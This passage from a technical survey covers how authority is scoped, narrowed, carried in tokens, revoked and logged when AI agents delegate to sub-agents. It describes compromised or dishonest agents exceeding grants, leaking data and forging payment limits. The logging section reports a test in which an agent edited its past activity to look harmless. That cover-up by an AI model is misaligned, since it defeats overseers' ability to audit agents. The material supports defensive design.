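Muruaga, whose monitor for forbidden combinations appeared in the previous section, defines the intersection precisely. A scope has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted action types A, the permitted classes of data D, and the forbidden combinations X. When a parent with scope S₁ starts a child with role S₂, the child receives:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

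The permissions intersect, so the child keeps only what both scopes allow. The prohibitions accumulate, so the child is bound by every ban in either scope. For Ana's checker, with invented data classes and one ban added to the role, this gives:

| Part of the scope | Parent | Checker role | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources (R) | Q2 finance, Q3 finance | Q3 finance, HR | Q3 finance |
| Actions (A) | Read, send | Read, write | Read |
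| Data classes (D) | Internal, confidential | Confidential, restricted | Confidential |
| Forbidden combinations (X) | None | Read with write | Read with write |

The ban on combining reading with writing has no effect on this child because it can't write. The ban stays in the scope because no agent further down the chain may remove a restriction.

The order in which the system combines scopes doesn't affect the result, and combining a scope with itself leaves it unchanged. A compromised checker therefore can't recover lost authority by starting a helper with a broad role. If it starts one under a role limited to HR files, the helper's resources are {Q3 finance} ∩ {HR}, which is empty.

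Because the four sets are separate, every permitted action applies to every permitted resource. The company couldn't use them, for example, to let the orchestrator read both quarters but send only Q3. Muruaga's monitor can add that rule through the task's declared purpose, which may list the permitted resources for each type of action.

The software around the agents computes the child's scope and signs it, so neither parent nor child can edit the result. In Muruaga's tests, this took a median of 0.015 milliseconds per sub-agent on an otherwise idle laptop processor.

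### Sharing a budget

A scope limits what an agent may do but not how often. Muruaga therefore adds a budget with six ceilings, set when the session starts. They cover delegation depth, total potential for harm, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. A sub-agent's ceilings cannot exceed its parent's.

When several sub-agents run at once, the system also needs to check that their combined budgets don't exceed what the parent has left. Three checkers can read the same folder without using it up, but each call one makes leaves fewer for the others. Suppose the parent has 70 calls left and wants to give three parallel checkers 40 each. Each grant is below 70, but together they total 120 calls, 50 more than the parent has.

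The system could reserve 23 of the 70 calls for each of the three children, leaving one for the parent, but if a checker finishes early, its remaining calls go unused. Alternatively, each child could have a limit of 40 calls and draw on a shared counter that stops all the agents at 70. One runaway checker could then use 40 calls and leave 30 for the other two.

With a shared counter, the system must check how many calls remain and subtract the new one in a single indivisible step, just as the monitor for forbidden combinations has to decide one call at a time.

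### Why reach can't grow along a chain

Muruaga proves that a child can never reach a resource that its parent couldn't. The proof covers one delegation chain and uses one of the six ceilings, the total potential for harm. Each resource r has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, for the harm that its misuse could do. Let β be an agent's ceiling and u the amount already used. With R as the agent's permitted resources, its reach is:

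reach = {r ∈ R : blast(r) ≤ β − u}

Now take any resource r that the child can reach.

1. The child's resources come from an intersection with the parent's, so r is among the parent's resources too.
2. The child's ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and the child starts with the parent's used amount already counted against it. So β − u is no larger for the child than for the parent.
3. Since blast(r) fits within the child's remaining budget, it also fits within the parent's. The parent can therefore reach r.

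The same argument applies to the child's own children, and so to every step of the chain.

Suppose the parent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.2, which leaves 0.8. Muruaga's sample scores are 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.72 for a customer's personal record, so the parent can reach both if its scope allows them. By default, a child's ceiling is 0.7 times its parent's, so this child's ceiling is 0.7. Subtracting the 0.2 its parent has used leaves 0.5, so the child can reach only the document.

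The proof holds only if the surrounding software computes every scope correctly and uses the same scores throughout the chain, and if the child's used amount stays at least as high as the parent's. Suppose the parent uses another 0.5 while the child is running, leaving the parent with 0.3. If nobody updates the child's count, the child still has 0.5 left and can reach the shared document when its parent no longer can. A system that copies the balance only once, at the start, therefore loses the guarantee.

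The theorem also allows reach to stay the same at each step, as happens under plain inheritance. It doesn't limit the combined harm parallel children could do. It also covers only the actions a child takes itself, so a compromised checker that can't send mail can still write a misleading report to an orchestrator that has permission to send it. Preventing this requires a rule that tracks influence between agents, such as the one FORGE applies to its event graph.

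Muruaga tested the code on 99 delegation chains of two to eight steps. It allowed the 23 requests it should have and denied the other 76. Since Muruaga also wrote the test cases, the results mainly show that the code matches the definitions.

### Limits on purpose and destination

Ana's checker may read the Q3 files, but this doesn't settle where it may send what it reads. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor whose grants specify where the holder may send data. Each grant also records its holder, the purpose of the work, the labels of the data the holder may move, the permitted operations, how many more times the holder may delegate, and whether the grant has been revoked.

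Their main example is a confidential contract. The user asks an orchestrator for a summary, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to a sub-agent:

| Limit | Orchestrator | Formatting sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | `contract.summarize` | `contract.summarize/format` |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| Destinations | The user, internal systems | The user |

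A purpose is written like a folder path, and the child's purpose must be the same as the parent's or lie beneath it. If the orchestrator asks for a child that can also write to an outside web address, DelegateGuard refuses to create the child. Muruaga's operation would instead create the child without that destination. Refusing exposes the mistake immediately, whereas silently removing the destination lets the child start work that may fail later.

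The monitor enforces the limit on purpose by comparing the purpose stated for an action with the one in the grant, but it can't determine why the agent is acting. Attackers who manipulated the purpose gained nothing in the tests because the limits on data and destinations still applied. Those two limits seem to provide most of the protection.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five office workflows with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. With DelegateGuard, the agents also completed all 45 runs that had no attack.

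All nine leaks came from a code-review workflow, in which the sub-agent's legitimate job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. Narrowing the sub-agent's permissions could not have stopped them, because the monitor checks who is acting, for what purpose, with which labels and towards which destination, but not the text. A harmless comment and one that contains the secret match on all of these, so the monitor must allow both or block both. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this for any monitor that ignores content, and recommend also checking the text sent to destinations that outsiders can read. The check they tried stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate workflows.

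In a related test with scripted agents, DelegateGuard and a plain allow list of destinations leaked at the same rate, 20%. But DelegateGuard blocked all ten cases designed to exploit gaps in the allow list, which blocked none of them. In five of these cases, a sub-agent tried to act after someone had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard's benefit over an allow list therefore depends on how often a company cancels running work or handles several kinds of data with one tool.

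### Types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, borrow from contract law, where delegation transfers a duty on stated terms. They distinguish six types:

| Type | What limits the delegate | Example for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing beyond the delegator's own authority | The orchestrator may do anything that Ana may do |
| Scoped | A subset of actions or resources | It may only read Q3 finance files |
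| Conditional | Facts that must be true at the time | It may act only from the company network |
| Depth-bounded | The number of further delegations, K | With K = 1 it may start a checker, which may start nobody |
| Temporal | A start or end time | Its authority ends at six o'clock |
| Group | Approval from several principals | Ana and the payroll manager must both agree |

A system can combine most of these kinds of delegation. For example, the orchestrator might hold a scoped delegation that also expires at six o'clock. Full delegation with a condition attached is a conditional delegation.

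Ibrahim and Li store users, agents, delegations and resources as a graph and use it to work out an agent's access at each request. An agent may open a folder only if a chain of delegations leads to the agent from a user who may open the folder, and the agent has a running session in the part of the organisation to which the folder belongs. If Ana loses access to the finance files, her orchestrator and its checker lose access too at the next request.

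The policy's author still has to define which scopes count as narrower. One folder is clearly narrower than the whole drive, but it is less clear whether editing one budget is narrower than reading all of them. Group delegation also needs a separate trusted component to confirm the approvals, because the graph's rules can't count them.

### Approval that ends with the session

A sub-agent may also need permission that its predecessor obtained. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a test of FORGE on MALADE, a system of agents that looks for evidence linking a type of drug to a health problem. One agent passes questions to another, which queries the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. The policy allows a query only if the agent has first registered its use of the database and received approval, and if it is working for a user with the right role.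 In simplified form:

```
Allow(x) :- QueriesDrugLabels(x),
            DependsSameAgent(x, y), Approval(y),
            HasRole("fda-access").
```

The condition `DependsSameAgent` holds only if the approval belongs to the same session of the same agent as the query.

The researchers ran three medical questions five times each with GPT-4.1:

| Result over 15 runs | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
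| Unauthorised database accesses | 40 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 15 | 15 |
| Average time per run | 59.4 seconds | 67.3 seconds |
| Average cost per run | 5.9 cents | 7.1 cents |

FORGE blocked 40 queries in the protected runs. Each time an agent handed over a question about a drug, it started a new session of the querying agent, with no approval in its history. The querying agent tried to query the database, received a refusal with an explanation, registered, and tried again. These extra steps account for the added time and cost.

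Each approval covers only one session. Reusing it for every later session would have avoided most of the refusals, but the next session has a different instruction and may be working on a different drug, so the first approval is little reason to allow it. A reusable approval would also authorise an attacker's query if an injected instruction caused an agent to start the new session. Asking again is sensible unless the approver accepts every request without looking at it, in which case it only adds delay.

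This test of MALADE involved no attacker, so the 40 accesses skipped approval but were not leaks. All 15 answers were right in both setups, but three questions are too few to show that such rules rarely affect accuracy.

### Limits on depth and number

Codex allows six open sub-agents at a time and one level of delegation by default, according to Vaughan (2026), in *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation*. The user's session counts as level zero, so a sub-agent can't start others unless somebody raises the limit. If every agent may start six more, raising the limit to two levels allows 6 + 36 = 42 sub-agents, and raising it to three allows 258. The cap on open sub-agents stops them from all running at once, but an agent can still start any number one after another over a long session unless there is also a limit on the total or on spending.

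Limits on delegation depth do less for security than one might expect. If each child's scope is intersected with its parent's, an agent at the fifth level has no more authority than its ancestor at the first. In one DelegateGuard test, allowing deeper delegation than the task needed let no additional attacks through. Depth matters more for cost and supervision, since every level is another place where an instruction can lose a restriction or an attacker can take over an agent.

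Someone must also decide when an agent may delegate. Codex originally started sub-agents only when the user asked for them in the prompt, and instructions stored in a project couldn't override this. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, describes a newer mode in which Codex may start them whenever delegation seems useful. The caps and the parent's sandbox still apply in this mode, and they matter more because the user may not know that a sub-agent exists.

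### Stopping sub-agents that are still running

Suppose Ana cancels her request while the checker is waiting in a queue. The orchestrator stops, but the checker may resume ten minutes later with permissions that still work. DelegateGuard prevents this by also revoking every grant derived from a revoked one. Before each action, the monitor checks that every ancestor's grant is still active, so the checker cannot act after Ana cancels, even if it never receives a message.

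Revoking the checker's authority doesn't stop its program, which can keep running the model and spending money until something shuts it down. An email it has already sent can't be recalled. The system should therefore end the process too, after revoking the grant. If it ended the process first, a queue might restart the checker with its authority intact before the grant was revoked.

An expiry time is a useful backup when a cancellation gets lost. Muruaga's signed scopes expire, and the monitor refuses any call made under an expired scope. The DelegateGuard prototype doesn't include expiry times, though a company could add them.

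Some sub-agents are meant to keep running after their parent's turn ends. On Cloudflare's platform, a developer can start one in the background for a long import, set a maximum running time, and name a function that receives the result. When a parent waits for a sub-agent instead, it may stop waiting before the sub-agent finishes. The error message then shows whether the sub-agent was still running at that moment. If it was and the parent tries again, the second sub-agent could send an email that the first one also sends. Cloudflare gives each run an identifier and never starts a duplicate under the same one, so the parent can avoid this by reusing the identifier.

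A forgotten sub-agent can also ask for permission. OpenAI notes that approval requests in Codex can come from agents the user isn't viewing. Vaughan adds that Codex labels each request with its source and lets the user open that agent's conversation before responding. A user who approves a request without looking could restart work that everyone thought had ended. Linking each request to its task, and dropping the request when the user cancels that task, would be safer than relying on the label.

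### Do narrow grants break tasks?

Developers have a practical reason to let sub-agents inherit all their parent's permissions, because a sub-agent that has them rarely fails for lack of one. With narrow grants, somebody has to predict what the parent and each child will need. The checker, for example, might have to compare the opening balance with Q2 or find September's correction in the Q4 folder.

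Tran-Truong and colleagues measured what happens when the first grant, from which all the others derive, contains a mistake. They kept the monitor the same and replayed 45 attacks and 45 legitimate actions:

| First grant | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the task needs | 0 | 0 |
| One extra outside destination | 30 | 0 |
| Data labels missing | 0 | 0 |
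| Data labels missing and one extra outside destination | 30 | 0 |
| One unneeded operation | 0 | 0 |
| Permission to transmit missing | 0 | 45 |

The objection is correct that a grant can be too narrow to be useful, since one missing permission blocked every legitimate action. But adding one destination for convenience let two-thirds of the attacks succeed, and the only attacks that still failed were those that acted after a cancellation. The perfect score in the first row is also less reassuring than it looks, because each workflow had one legitimate destination and the researchers knew it in advance.

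A grant that is too narrow usually fails quickly and somebody fixes it, while one that is too wide causes no trouble until an attack. With sub-agents, though, a grant that is too narrow can also go unnoticed, because the orchestrator receives only the child's final message. A checker that couldn't open September's correction might report that the figures agree, and Ana would never learn of the refusal. The system could attach the enforcement point's list of refused calls to the checker's report instead of depending on the checker to mention them.

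The system can resolve some missing permissions without a person's approval. If the checker needs Q2, which the orchestrator can already access, the system can start a new checker under a role that includes it. Even if an attacker prompted the change, the new checker could access only what the orchestrator already can. Q4 is outside the orchestrator's scope, so that request has to go to Ana or someone else with the authority to grant it.

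How narrow the default should be depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A coding agent that works in one developer's folder, inside a sandbox without network access, can reasonably let its sub-agents inherit all its permissions, because the developer can usually undo a bad edit. Ana's company handles confidential records and can't take back an email, so it should start with the intersection and add permissions on request.

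## Credentials that carry delegated authority between services

So far, the software that works out the checker's scope has run inside Ana's company. Suppose the company moves its finance records to an outside provider. When the checker requests the third-quarter files, the provider's service can't access the company's policy engine or Ana's instruction. It receives only the request and the attached credential, so the credential has to show who the checker is acting for and what the checker may do.

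On the web, that credential is usually a token, a short piece of data that an authorization server signs and the caller attaches to each request. The service checks the signature and reads the permissions in the token. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use a leaked token just as the agent would.

### Impersonation and delegation

The simplest arrangement gives the orchestrator a token that identifies only Ana. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, calls this impersonation. The token may still have a narrow scope or a short life, but the provider can't tell the orchestrator from Ana. If an agent deletes a file, the provider's log will show that Ana did.

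With delegation, the token identifies both Ana, whose rights are in use, and the orchestrator, which is using them. The provider can then refuse deletions by agents while still allowing Ana to delete files herself. Red Hat recommends delegation for agents. It warns that under impersonation, anyone who takes over an agent can do everything the user's token allows, and the audit trail records only one identity once agents call other agents.

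### Exchanging tokens along a chain

Token Exchange lets an agent or service trade one token for another that suits its next call. For Ana's report, it could work like this:

1. Ana logs in, and the orchestrator receives a token that names her and permits reading records and sending mail.
2. The orchestrator sends the authorization server Ana's token, a second token that identifies the orchestrator, and the name of the service it wants to call, here the checker. The server returns a token that names Ana as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor.
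3. The checker receives this token with its instruction. It exchanges the token for one that the records service will accept, and asks only for permission to read.

The last token might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://records.provider.example",
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
  "scope": "records.read",
  "exp": 1791900000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "checker",
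    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The `iss` field names the token's issuer, `aud` names the service that should accept it, `sub` names the subject, and `exp` gives the expiry time. The outer `act` field names the current actor, and the `act` field nested inside it names the previous actor.

The nested field records the orchestrator's part but doesn't restrict anything. Jones and colleagues require a service to base access decisions on the top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. If the provider stopped trusting the orchestrator after an incident, it couldn't refuse the checker's request just because the orchestrator appears in the history. The company's authorization server would have to refuse the exchange. Ana's original token can help, because its optional `may_act` field can name the party allowed to act for her.

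The exchange doesn't guarantee attenuation either. The checker can request a smaller scope and the server can issue one, but the standard leaves this to local policy. If the server gave the checker more authority than the orchestrator had, the token would still be well-formed and its history accurate.

A Red Hat demonstration uses the nested `act` fields to restrict access. Its policy engine intersects the permissions of everyone in the chain and refuses any agent that isn't acting for a user. In one example, Bob can open three of five documents himself but only two through a summarising agent. This is a sensible way to enforce attenuation, but it departs from the standard's rule against using earlier actors in access decisions. The sample tokens also reverse the standard's order by putting the agent in `sub` and the user in the innermost `act`. A service that followed the standard would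 therefore mistake the agent for the user whose rights are being used. As a result, two organisations that both support nested actors could interpret the same token differently.

### Drafts that would fill the gaps

Several proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, address these gaps. All are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless renewed.

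McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. That version expires on 1 November 2026. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose rules for preserving the chain of actors across successive exchanges. In the weaker variants, services rely on the authorization server to report the chain correctly. In the stronger ones, each actor also signs a proof of its own step, which an auditor can check later. A company can reveal the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. Hiding earlier actors protects confidential business relationships but prevents the service from applying rules that depend on those actors. The draft expires on 17 December 2026.

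A third draft, *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes an optional mode that limits the total authority of a group of agents. The authorization server issues one token for the whole group and a narrower one for each member. The group's token sets the permitted resources, services and operations and a maximum number of accesses. Members may not exceed these limits, individually or combined. This would prevent three checkers from receiving 40 calls each when their parent has only 70 left. The draft expires on 31 December 2026, and its intended status is experimental.

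Other drafts are less complete. When Prakash (2026) reviewed the AIMS draft in *AIP*, its authorization section read "TODO Security". A company that needs multi-agent delegation now can build on Token Exchange, but it will have to choose its own rules for the chain and should expect to revise them.

### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

With Token Exchange, an orchestrator that starts twenty short-lived sub-agents must get up to twenty new tokens from the authorization server. A capability token, which contains its holder's permissions, can avoid these requests if the holder can add restrictions to it.

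Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, work this way. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code. The issuer holds a root key k and starts with an identifier, id. Each restriction, or caveat, changes the code:

- s₀ = HMAC(k, id)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "folder is finance/2026-Q3")
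- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation is read")

Suppose the orchestrator holds the macaroon with the first caveat and the code s₁. It adds the second caveat, using s₁ as the key to compute s₂, and gives the checker both caveats and s₂. The checker can add a third caveat in the same way. It can't remove the second, because that would require s₁, which it can't compute from s₂. The records service, which has k, recomputes the codes from the start and allows the request only if the final code matches and every caveat is satisfied.

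Every service that checks a macaroon needs the root key, and Prakash points out that each could therefore forge one. This may be acceptable inside one company, but Ana's company probably wouldn't want its records provider able to create credentials for its other services.

Macaroons also don't determine how narrow the first grant should be. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, an agent system that selects a scope by comparing its meaning with the task's and then uses macaroons to pass it on. The cryptography stops later agents from widening that scope, but it can't correct a poor initial choice.

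### One token, narrowed twice

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) replaces the shared key with public-key signatures. Each party signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't create new signatures. AIP calls its credentials invocation-bound capability tokens. The token is an ordinary signed token for a single call and a list of blocks for a delegation chain, where each delegating agent adds a block with less authority than the one before.

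In Prakash's example, an orchestrator delegates to a research agent, which delegates to a temporary sub-agent:

| Block | Signer | Recipient | Tools | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person or system that starts the task | Orchestrator | All | $5.00 |
| 1 | Orchestrator | Research agent | Search, browse | $0.50 |
| 2 | Research agent | Temporary sub-agent | Search | $0.10 |

When the sub-agent calls the search tool, the service checks all the signatures and the expiry time, and checks that each block is no broader than its parent. Here, {search} ⊆ {search, browse}, and block 0 includes both tools. The spending limits fall at each step, and the two delegations are within block 0's maximum of three. If the sub-agent tried to browse, the service would refuse, although the orchestrator and the research agent may both browse.

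The spending limit applies to each token separately, and Prakash leaves the shared total to the software that runs the agents. Each delegation must also include a reason, but the service checks only that the text isn't empty.

Prakash ran 100 attempts at each of six kinds of attack, and AIP rejected all 600. Ordinary signed tokens rejected four of the six kinds. The other two, exceeding the maximum depth and leaving the reason blank, break rules that AIP adds to those of ordinary tokens. The result is better evidence that the implementation follows its own rules than that AIP resists attackers. A stolen token still works until it expires.

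The tokens appear to add little overhead. In a task that lasted about 2.7 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, delegating and checking a token took an average of 2.35 milliseconds. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. Prakash measured this over only ten runs and on one machine, so the figures don't include the delay of fetching public keys from another organisation.

### What the common protocols require

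Agents can use such tokens only if the services they call accept them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, builds on OAuth instead, but authorization is optional. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the specification's official site, servers that support authorization over the web should follow its OAuth rules, while tools that run as local programs should take their credentials from their environment, such as settings on the user's computer.

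Many developers have used that freedom to leave authorization out. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of roughly 2,000 MCP servers.

The July 2026 revision of the protocol, which Anthropic created, requires a client requesting a token to name the server it will use the token with. That server must check that the token was meant for it. If Ana's orchestrator mistakenly sends a token for the calendar server to the records server, the records server should reject it. This protection is fully effective only if the authorization server can tie tokens to particular services.

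These rules cover the agent's call to the tool server but not the calls that the server then makes to other services. Suppose the checker calls an MCP server that has to query the outside provider. The server must not pass on the checker's token, but tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (blog post, May 2026) explains that the specification leaves the alternative to developers. The server could use Token Exchange and keep Ana's name in the chain. It could also use its own service account, which would make it a potential confused deputy like the orchestrator in Ana's company. Descope, which sells login software, says that the July revision added six requirements, all of which formalise what mature authorization servers already did. This suggests that the revision left the handling of onward calls open.

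Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for exchanging messages and tasks between agents, has a similar gap. Zhou and Zhang note that A2A and MCP standardise how endpoints authenticate each other and support broad scopes, but don't tie authority to individual operations. An A2A agent publishes a card that describes itself, and Prakash observes that nothing in the protocol verifies the identity on the card. Each time one agent passes work to another, it makes a new request in its own name. The recipient can authenticate the calling agent without learning whether the user authorised the work.

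### Permission to make contact

SAGA, a research system for governing agents, addresses the earlier step of deciding whether one agent may contact another at all. Each agent belongs to a user with a verified identity, who writes a contact policy specifying which agents may contact it and for how long. A central service, the Provider, registers users and agents and enforces these policies.

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes how one agent gets access to another. To contact an auditor's agent, Ana's orchestrator first requests a one-time key from the Provider, which checks the auditor's contact policy before supplying it. The orchestrator presents the key to the auditor's agent, which creates an access token for that orchestrator only. When the token expires, the orchestrator has to return to the Provider.

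With a longer-lasting token, agents contact the Provider less often, but an attacker has more time to use a compromised agent. *SAGA* (2025) makes the token's lifetime configurable. Everyone must use the same Provider because protocols between Providers don't exist yet.

SAGA could show the auditor's agent that Ana's orchestrator is allowed to contact it. But it doesn't carry Ana's authority through the orchestrator to other agents, so the auditor's agent would still need other evidence that Ana asked for what the orchestrator requests.

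### A valid signature on a larger amount

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested one way to supply that evidence, using an artificial health-insurance claim with four parties. A client starts the claim, a patient's agent states what it may authorise, a hospital's agent validates it, and an insurer's agent makes the final decision.

The protection added to A2A has three layers. The first is a signed description of the current caller. The second is evidence of the authority inherited from the start of the workflow, including the maximum payment and the path. The third is a signature on each request. The receiving agent refuses the request if any check fails.

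| Protection | Median processing time | Data in the request |
|---|---|---|
| A2A alone | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| With caller description | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| With inherited authority as well | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| With signed requests as well | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The times exclude the network. With all three layers, 5% of runs took longer than about 13 milliseconds.

The prototype rejected 14 of 15 adversarial conditions, including altered payments, false senders, expired evidence and repeated requests. In the other condition, the researchers added permission to approve the reimbursement to the scope that the patient's agent passed to the hospital. The path check accepted the change because it compares the order of the parties and the final destination, but not the parties' scopes. The researchers tested this component in isolation. To make the same change in a complete request,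 an outsider would also need the secret that protects the evidence.

A separate experiment assumed that the hospital's agent was dishonest. The agents that create or check evidence of authority share a single HMAC secret, so the hospital's agent had it legitimately. That agent raised the payment limit from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, produced matching evidence with the shared secret, and signed the new request with its own key. The request passed all of the insurer's checks. The HMAC code showed that someone with the secret had produced the evidence, but not that the amount was still what the patient's agent had set.

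Separate signing keys would solve only part of this problem. If the patient's agent had signed the original limit with a private key, the hospital couldn't have forged the agent's signature on a limit of EUR 9,000, but it could still have added its own correctly signed statement that the limit was now EUR 9,000. A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scope narrowed. The insurer should also compare the scopes and accept a chain S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ only if Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ at every step. Here the comparison would fail because 9,000 is more than 120.

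AIP includes both checks, but Prakash assumes that the service performs them correctly. Macaroons would have prevented the change only if the hospital didn't hold the root key, and without that key it couldn't have checked the macaroons itself. Donno and colleagues suggest remedies of this kind but didn't test them. Their workflow also followed a fixed path that every party knew in advance, which is easier to check than a path that agents create by choosing their own helpers.

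### Expiry and revocation

Even a correctly narrowed credential can remain valid after the reason for it has ended. If Ana cancels her request, revoking her token may not stop the checker. Jones and colleagues explain that Token Exchange creates no close link between an old token and the new one, so revoking the first doesn't automatically revoke the second, although a system may add that feature.

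The usual way to limit the damage from a leaked credential is to make it expire quickly. AIP recommends tokens that last less than an hour, or a few minutes for temporary sub-agents. An organisation can publish a list of revoked credentials, but AIP's published software doesn't check it. At one call every ten seconds, an hour-long token leaked just after it is issued could permit up to 360 unwanted calls.

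A service can reduce that risk by checking each token with the authorization server, but it may cache the answer to save time. Let v be the number of calls per second, T the number of seconds a service caches an approval, and δ the delay in seconds before a revocation notice arrives. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest planning for about v(T + δ) calls after a revocation. At two calls per second, with approvals cached for 60 seconds and a 5-second delay, that is 2 × 65 = 130 calls.

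Revocation also can't recover information that an agent has already read. Zhou and Zhang point out that a stored result can remain after the agent loses access to its source. Ana's company would have to find and delete such copies separately.

### When several grants reach one agent

Revocation is harder when an agent received the same permission from more than one source. Suppose the finance and HR orchestrators both let a long-running checker use the staff directory, and the checker passes that permission to a formatter. If finance withdraws its grant, the checker and the formatter should keep their access through HR.

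Liu and colleagues propose a rule for such cases. They represent the delegations of a permission as a graph G, with an arrow for each grant. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that a trusted starting point can reach by following the arrows. If somebody withdraws grant e, the agents that should lose the permission are:

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

These are the agents that could be reached before but can't be reached any more. Two simpler methods give different results:

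| Grant withdrawn | Agents that should lose access | Revoking everything downstream | Revoking downstream within one organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance's grant to the checker, with HR's still valid | None | Checker and formatter | Checker and formatter |
| The checker's only grant, when another company runs the formatter | Checker and formatter | Checker and formatter | Checker only |

In the first row, one organisation runs all the agents, and both simple methods interrupt legitimate work. In the second row, revoking within one organisation leaves the other company's formatter with access it should have lost, which is the more dangerous mistake.

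Grants withdrawn at the same time also need to be evaluated together. If finance and HR both withdraw their grants, a system that evaluates each withdrawal separately will find that the other grant still supports the checker, so it will revoke nothing. Liu and colleagues found that, in random graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled sets of withdrawals.

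They also replayed 1,960 single withdrawals from workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for multi-agent systems. Revoking everything downstream gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and revoking within one organisation in 49.0%. VERA was right every time, as expected, since its rule defines the right answer. The researchers designed the workflows, so these percentages don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

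VERA lets other companies check a revocation by having organisations sign the grants they make and the complete list of grants that each of their agents has accepted. A dishonest issuer then can't make an agent appear to have lost its access by leaving out one of its grants. But VERA doesn't notify companies of revocations, and a company that hasn't learned of one will continue to accept the old grant.

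The rule also assumes that any one surviving grant is enough, so it doesn't suit a permission that needs approval from both finance and HR. It doesn't settle whether the checker may use HR's grant to finish the task that finance cancelled. If the checker did so, it would be a confused deputy again, using a valid credential for the wrong task. The service should therefore check the delegation chain behind each request, as well as whether the checker still has access through someone.

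## Logging tool calls and checking them for misuse

Suppose a confidential correction to September's figures turns up at the supplier's office a week after Ana's report went out. The company needs to find out which agents opened the correction, who authorised them and where its contents went. The enforcement point checked every call before it ran, but those checks help the investigation only if the enforcement point also recorded them.

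Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

### A record of one call

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by its delegation chain, operation, target, arguments, scope, session context and provenance. Muruaga's monitor also records the policy version and the decision, and it enforces bans on certain combinations.

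Suppose Ana's checker learned from the third-quarter records that the correction was in the fourth-quarter folder. That folder was outside its scope, so the enforcement point held the call until Ana approved it. The record might look like this:

```
{
  "record": "r-2041",
  "time": "2026-10-13T13:41:07Z",
  "trace": "7c1e…",
  "chain": ["ana", "orchestrator", "checker-17"],
  "tool": "read_records",
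  "arguments": { "file": "finance/2026-Q4/sept-correction" },
  "policy_version": "finance-agents-31",
  "decision": "allow",
  "reason": "outside Q3 scope; one-time approval",
  "approval": { "by": "ana", "request_digest": "9f2c…" },
  "inputs": ["r-2036", "r-2038"]
}
```

The policy version matters because rules change, and a call that today's rules forbid may have been allowed in October. The reason shows that a person approved this call and that no standing rule covered it. The digest ties Ana's approval to this exact request.

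By the time of the call, the checker had received the orchestrator's instruction and the third-quarter files, and the `inputs` field points to the records of both. If the field also pointed to the supplier's invoice, the investigator would know that text from an outside party might have prompted the call.

The enforcement point writes this record before the call runs, so the outcome needs a record of its own:

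```
{
  "record": "r-2042",
  "completes": "r-2041",
  "status": "ok",
  "files_returned": 1,
  "result_digest": "b07a…"
}
```

If the log contains r-2041 but no entry recording its outcome, the call may or may not have run, and the investigator has to ask the records provider. Refused calls need log entries too, since a series of refusals is often the earliest sign of trouble.

The agent shouldn't be able to write or change any of this. In a UK government test described below, an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless after somebody challenged it.

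### Linking parent and child records

Finding out how the checker came to exist takes more than one record. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does as it runs, can link these records. Its basic unit is the span, which covers one operation from start to finish. Each span carries its own ID, its parent's ID, and a trace ID shared by all spans from the same request.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define operations called `invoke_agent`, for running an agent, and `execute_tool`, for running a tool. With short invented IDs, Ana's request would produce this tree:

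```
invoke_agent orchestrator          id 1
  execute_tool start_checker       id 2, parent 1
    invoke_agent checker           id 3, parent 2
      execute_tool read_records    id 4, parent 3
  execute_tool send_email          id 5, parent 1
```

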